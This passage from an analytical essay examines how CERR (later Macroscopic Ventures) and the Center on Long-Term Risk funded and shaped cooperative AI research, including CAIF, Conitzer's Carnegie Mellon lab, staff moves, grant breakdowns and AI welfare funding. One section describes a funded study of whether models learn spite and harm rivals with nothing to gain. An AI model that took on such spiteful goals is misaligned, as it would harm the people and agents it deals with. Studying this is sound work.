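| September 2021 | CERR commits $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University |

CERR's money therefore can't explain the paper or the workshop. DeepMind employed most of the authors, and GovAI, Dafoe's research centre in Oxford, helped organise the workshop. The name also came from the researchers, whose workshop statement used the term "Cooperative AI" and appeared at the web address that CAIF now uses. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* credits two papers that Graepel co-wrote with having "launched cooperative AI as a field". CAIF had reason to praise a new trustee's work, but it could also have claimed some of that credit for itself.

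There's little sign that CLR prompted the Dafoe paper. The authors thank 25 people for advice, none of whom appears on CLR's team pages. Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, two of CAIF's first trustees, are among the 25. CLR gave a talk at the Future of Humanity Institute, which housed GovAI, in the second half of 2020, but the workshop plan had already begun to circulate by then. CLR's ideas could still have reached the authors in other ways.

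CLR's ideas did reach the workshop. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, then both at Duke University, presented a workshop paper on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that leave no party worse off. Surrogate goals are one example. According to CLR, Oesterheld had worked out some of the concepts at its predecessor. Individual donors to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) had paid for much of the predecessor's work, so their gifts, though much smaller than CERR's grants, may have influenced the field's ideas before CERR made any large grant.

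The laboratory at Carnegie Mellon looks more like the donors' creation. In December 2020 CLR wrote that it planned to "build a field" around bargaining between AI systems that learn. It was also considering an academic institute, perhaps on decision theory and AI, and was in contact with several universities. Nine months later CERR committed its $3 million to Conitzer's new laboratory, which works on decision theory and game theory for AI agents. No document identifies the laboratory as the institute CLR had in mind, and Conitzer was already working on the subject. Without the money, he would probably have continued that work at Duke or Carnegie Mellon with a smaller group.

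### Who moved where?

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* says that CERR made three decisions "based in part" on recommendations from CLR's staff: the $15 million for CAIF, the $3 million for Carnegie Mellon and the investment in Anthropic. Three of CLR's staff then formed a team to set up CAIF. Ruairí Donnelly was president of CERR and chaired CLR's board that year, so CERR was taking advice from an organisation that its president oversaw and that needed its money.

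The phrase "in part" leaves open whether CLR proposed CAIF or only assessed someone else's proposal. CLR was satisfied with the size and rigour of its recommendations, but had made no progress on comparing whole fields systematically. It had usually looked into opportunities it heard about through people it already knew.

The table combines the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page with announcements by the other organisations.

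| Person | Roles |
|---|---|
| Jonas Vollmer | Co-founded CLR and co-led it until June 2020; co-founded CERR and co-led it under its later name, Macroscopic Ventures |
| Jesse Clifton | Wrote CLR's agenda and led CLR until January 2025; now a grantmaker at Macroscopic and a trustee of both CAIF and CLR |
| Lewis Hammond | CLR summer fellow in 2021; joined the team setting up CAIF; now CAIF's research director |
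| Caspar Oesterheld | CLR researcher, 2016–2018; doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he was assistant director of Conitzer's laboratory |
| Mia Taylor | CLR fellow in 2022, then researcher and joint head; received a CAIF grant in 2025; now a CLR trustee |

These moves fit the idea that the donors' circle built the field's institutions, but academics also joined CAIF. Five of the Dafoe paper's eight authors did so, two as trustees (Dafoe and Graepel) and three as advisers (Edward Hughes, Kate Larson and Joel Leibo). Hammond was an Oxford doctoral student who spent a few months at CLR, which is weak evidence that he shares its priorities. People also leave. Caspar Oesterheld's profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him at Redwood Research, where he works mainly on how well AI models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check.

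By late 2021 CLR and the academics were working together. Dafoe wrote a paper with Clifton and four others on agents that want to cooperate but disagree about what is fair. CLR was also studying what "differential progress on cooperation" would mean, and hoped that CAIF could use the results in its tests of AI agents. CAIF's mission statement now uses almost the same phrase. CLR may have supplied the term and some analysis, but Dafoe and his co-authors had already asked independently in 2020 which skills help cooperation more than coercion.

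### Sorting CAIF's grants

If CERR had wanted to buy research on s-risks through CAIF, the grants should be mainly about threats, coercion, spite and commitment. CAIF's published summaries allow a rough test, with the following rule:

- A grant is **close** to the s-risk agenda if the summary makes one of those four topics a main subject.
- It is **doubtful** if the summary mentions one of them among other things, or is about catastrophe or war without naming any of them.
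- All other grants are **general**.

The Cooperative AI Foundation listed 12 grants in December 2024 and another five in July 2025. The amounts below use $1.27 to the pound, $1.08 to the euro and 10.5 Swedish kronor to the dollar.

| Group | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 3 | $295,000 | 8% |
| Doubtful | 4 | $1,120,000 | 30% |
| General | 10 | $2,272,000 | 62% |
| All | 17 | $3,687,000 | 100% |

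General topics get most of the money whether the doubtful cases count as general or close. If they count as general, there are three close grants worth $295,000 and 14 general ones worth $3.39 million. If they count as close, there are seven close grants worth $1.42 million and 10 general ones worth $2.27 million.

The three close grants are £74,344 for Taylor's work at CLR on spite and other goals that concern other agents, about $61,000 for Sophia Hatz's project at Uppsala on coercive abilities, and $140,000 for Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes at Harvard. The Harvard researchers study how one agent can commit to a strategy that leads others to cooperate. Their applications are economic, and the committed "leader" may be whoever designs the rules, so a stricter judge would call the project general. That would leave two close grants, which make up 4% of the money.

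The doubtful cases are:

- $500,000 for Conitzer's laboratory, because the summary mentions "catastrophic cooperation failure" but none of the four topics
- $450,000 for the University of Washington and Berkeley to study how language models negotiate, which might also help people defend against coercive models
- $134,175 for a contest run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where commitment was one of several skills tested
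- 373,000 kronor (about $36,000) for a Stockholm peace research institute to examine whether interacting AI agents could threaten international security

The general group includes $500,000 for Stanford to study how people judge whether one agent helped or hindered another, and $233,264 for Harvard to design AI systems that serve several people with different preferences. Some of these projects might still help with s-risks. For example, University College London received £10,000 for work on agents that influence how their opponents learn. The aim was to steer opponents towards better outcomes for everyone, but an extortionist might use the same technique.

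The list is incomplete. As of July 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation had made four more grants that it hadn't yet published, and the count leaves out PhD fellowships. A few large awards could change the shares considerably.

CERR's direct gift to Carnegie Mellon changes these figures the most. The close topics get 66% of the combined money if the gift's $3 million is added to the $500,000 from CAIF and the doubtful cases count as close. Oesterheld's work on surrogate goals is a good reason to count at least part of the laboratory's research as close. So CERR seems to have directly funded a laboratory whose research is close to its own interests, while CAIF's money went to a much broader set of projects.

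Several grants enlarged existing work. CAIF says its money let a new Oxford laboratory add its first postdoctoral researcher and grow faster. The contest used an existing set of test games and attracted 672 submissions from 117 teams. CAIF also awarded $347,424 to Michael Wellman's group at Michigan to measure how well AI agents cooperate. The CLR Fund had supported Wellman before CAIF did, but CAIF's advisers would very likely have known of him anyway.

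### The grant to Mia Taylor

Taylor's project concerns how an AI model acquires goals about what happens to others. Suppose developers train a model on many texts in which people accept a loss to hurt a rival. They then train it further by trial and error, on tasks where hurting a rival earns points. The model may learn only to pursue points, or it may learn spite and go on hurting rivals when there is nothing to gain. Taylor planned to test whether more examples of spiteful behaviour in the earlier training make the model more likely to learn spite. The results could help developers train models to be cooperative.

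Spite is linked fairly directly to s-risks. A selfish agent may back down after its threat has failed if carrying it out would harm its own interests. A spiteful agent has less reason to back down because it values the other side's loss, and it may do harm without making a threat.

Her grant is also the clearest case of CAIF funding someone close to its own donors. Macroscopic funds both CAIF and CLR, and Taylor was one of CLR's leaders for part of 2025. Under CAIF's 2024 rules, a grant of this size needed approval from the trustees, who always included someone from Macroscopic. The summary doesn't list who took part in the decision.

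Still, the grant is under 3% of the money on the two lists, and spite is an obvious topic for a charity that promotes cooperation. CLR had also studied spite for longer than most. A preference for CLR itself would probably have shown up before 2025.

### AI welfare as a comparison

Macroscopic has also been an early funder of research on AI welfare. The EA Forum lists a New York University programme among Macroscopic's grantees. Granted AI adds Rethink Priorities, the specialist organisation Eleos AI and a second centre at the university, but gives no dates or amounts for these grants.

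The New York programme received a $6 million endowment in 2024. If the money came from Macroscopic, it was a third of the $18 million that CERR committed to cooperative AI. At a 4% return, the endowment would provide $240,000 a year, so the programme would depend less on its funder's continued goodwill than CAIF does.

Macroscopic seems to have used a similar approach in both fields, supporting a university group alongside a small specialist organisation. It can't have created everything it funded in either field. Rethink Priorities, for example, was already receiving money from EAF's fund in 2018. Eleos would be a better test of whether Macroscopic created part of the field, because a single early grant can decide whether a new organisation survives. That test would require knowing when Eleos began, when the grant arrived and how much of Eleos's first budget the grant covered.

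An early funder probably matters more in AI welfare than in cooperative AI. Companies have commercial reasons to make their agents cooperate, but less reason to find out whether their products can suffer. Macroscopic now openly lists AI welfare among its causes. The subject makes a donor's concern about suffering obvious, so the listing counts against the idea that Macroscopic hides that concern as a matter of policy.

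### Criticisms and replies

One criticism is that too few people, with too similar a background, decided what was worth studying. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff discuss the wider group of donors and charities concerned with extreme risks from AI. They cite other scholars' complaint that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and partly attribute this to the influence of a subculture devoted to rational thinking. Their chapter isn't about cooperative AI in particular, but CLR's admission that it relied on its own network fits the complaint. Campos and Schiff also note that funders get little feedback on whether their strategies work, because some of the events they fear lie in the future.

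Academics largely chose CAIF's projects, and the spread of topics supports this. But they had less say in the decisions that mattered most. CERR had chosen the field, the amount of funding and the laboratory at Carnegie Mellon before any open call. The academics who later chose projects also came from a fairly small group, including five co-authors of one paper.

Dependence on one donor affects researchers as well as organisations. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists Emanuel Tewolde, a doctoral student in Conitzer's laboratory. CERR's gift and CAIF's grant and fellowship have all supported that laboratory or its members, and nearly all of this money comes from the same source. A student there who came to think the whole approach was mistaken might hesitate to publish that view, even if nobody at Macroscopic would mind.

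Critics can also object that the donor played down its motives, perhaps because of the 2019 communication guidelines. A computer scientist who read CERR's 2021 statement would not have learned that CERR's founders feared that AI systems might threaten to cause torture, and might have wanted to know this before accepting the money. The motive wasn't secret, though, since CLR's public review of 2021 presented the growth of cooperative AI as part of its work to reduce s-risks. CAIF also didn't ask its grantees to share the concern.

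The best defence of the donors is that neglected work needs a first funder. For this reason, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) warns in its selection criteria that a result several groups are racing towards may not need its help. Larger partners did follow the first donors. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the full text of CAIF's $10 million call of 2026, lists 13 earlier works that it builds on. They range from one by Marvin Minsky in 1986 to several from 2025, and they include Clifton's agenda. Clifton was a CAIF trustee when the call came out, but Google DeepMind and the other partners put their names to it too.

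It's less clear that CERR's money brought these partners in. By 2026 companies were deploying AI agents widely, which gave DeepMind and the British government their own reasons to study them. The call is also further from the donors' original worry. Of its four priority areas, only the one on infrastructure mentions commitment, and none mentions threats or spite. As more funders join, s-risks may get a smaller share of attention even as total research grows.

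### What would show a counterfactual effect?

Growing interest in cooperative AI is ambiguous evidence of the donors' influence. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) reports 240 applications in *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 35% more than for the first cohort. Compared with the 150 in CAIF's earlier figures, the increase would be 60%. CAIF's summer schools and grants may have attracted some of these students, but AI agents also became much better and more widely used, which alone would have attracted applicants.

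It would be more informative to follow people whom CAIF almost funded. Suppose it traces 20 such applicants after two years and finds that 12 did the proposed research with other money. If its grantees would have been equally successful elsewhere, 60% of the work would have happened anyway:

$3.69 million × (1 − 0.6) = about $1.5 million of additional research

Even this estimate could be too high, since the applicants CAIF chose were presumably stronger and could have found other funders more easily. But those funders would then have had less to spend on other things.

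Grantees' earlier work can show whether the money changed what they studied. The Stanford researchers were building on a method for explaining how people judge physical causes, such as which ball knocked another off course, and proposed to apply it to agents that help or hinder each other. If they had no such plans before CAIF's call, the grant redirected their research. If a professor had worked on bargaining for 20 years and used a grant to hire one more student, the grant would have expanded existing research.

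To look for an effect on the field as a whole, someone could repeat the Dafoe paper's citation count. A shift after 2021 from games of pure conflict to games that allow cooperation would be consistent with the funding having had an effect. The evidence would be much stronger if the shift were larger than in a neighbouring field that had no early donor, and if it began among people who had received grants or attended CAIF's events.

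CLR's written recommendations to CERR from 2021 might be better evidence than any of these studies. They could show who first proposed CAIF, what else CERR considered doing with the $15 million, and whether Dafoe and his colleagues already had another backer. If DeepMind or a large American foundation had been ready to fund a similar organisation, CERR mainly got CAIF started sooner or changed who sat on its board. If nobody else was interested, CAIF would probably not have existed in 2021, and the case that CERR had a large effect would be much stronger.
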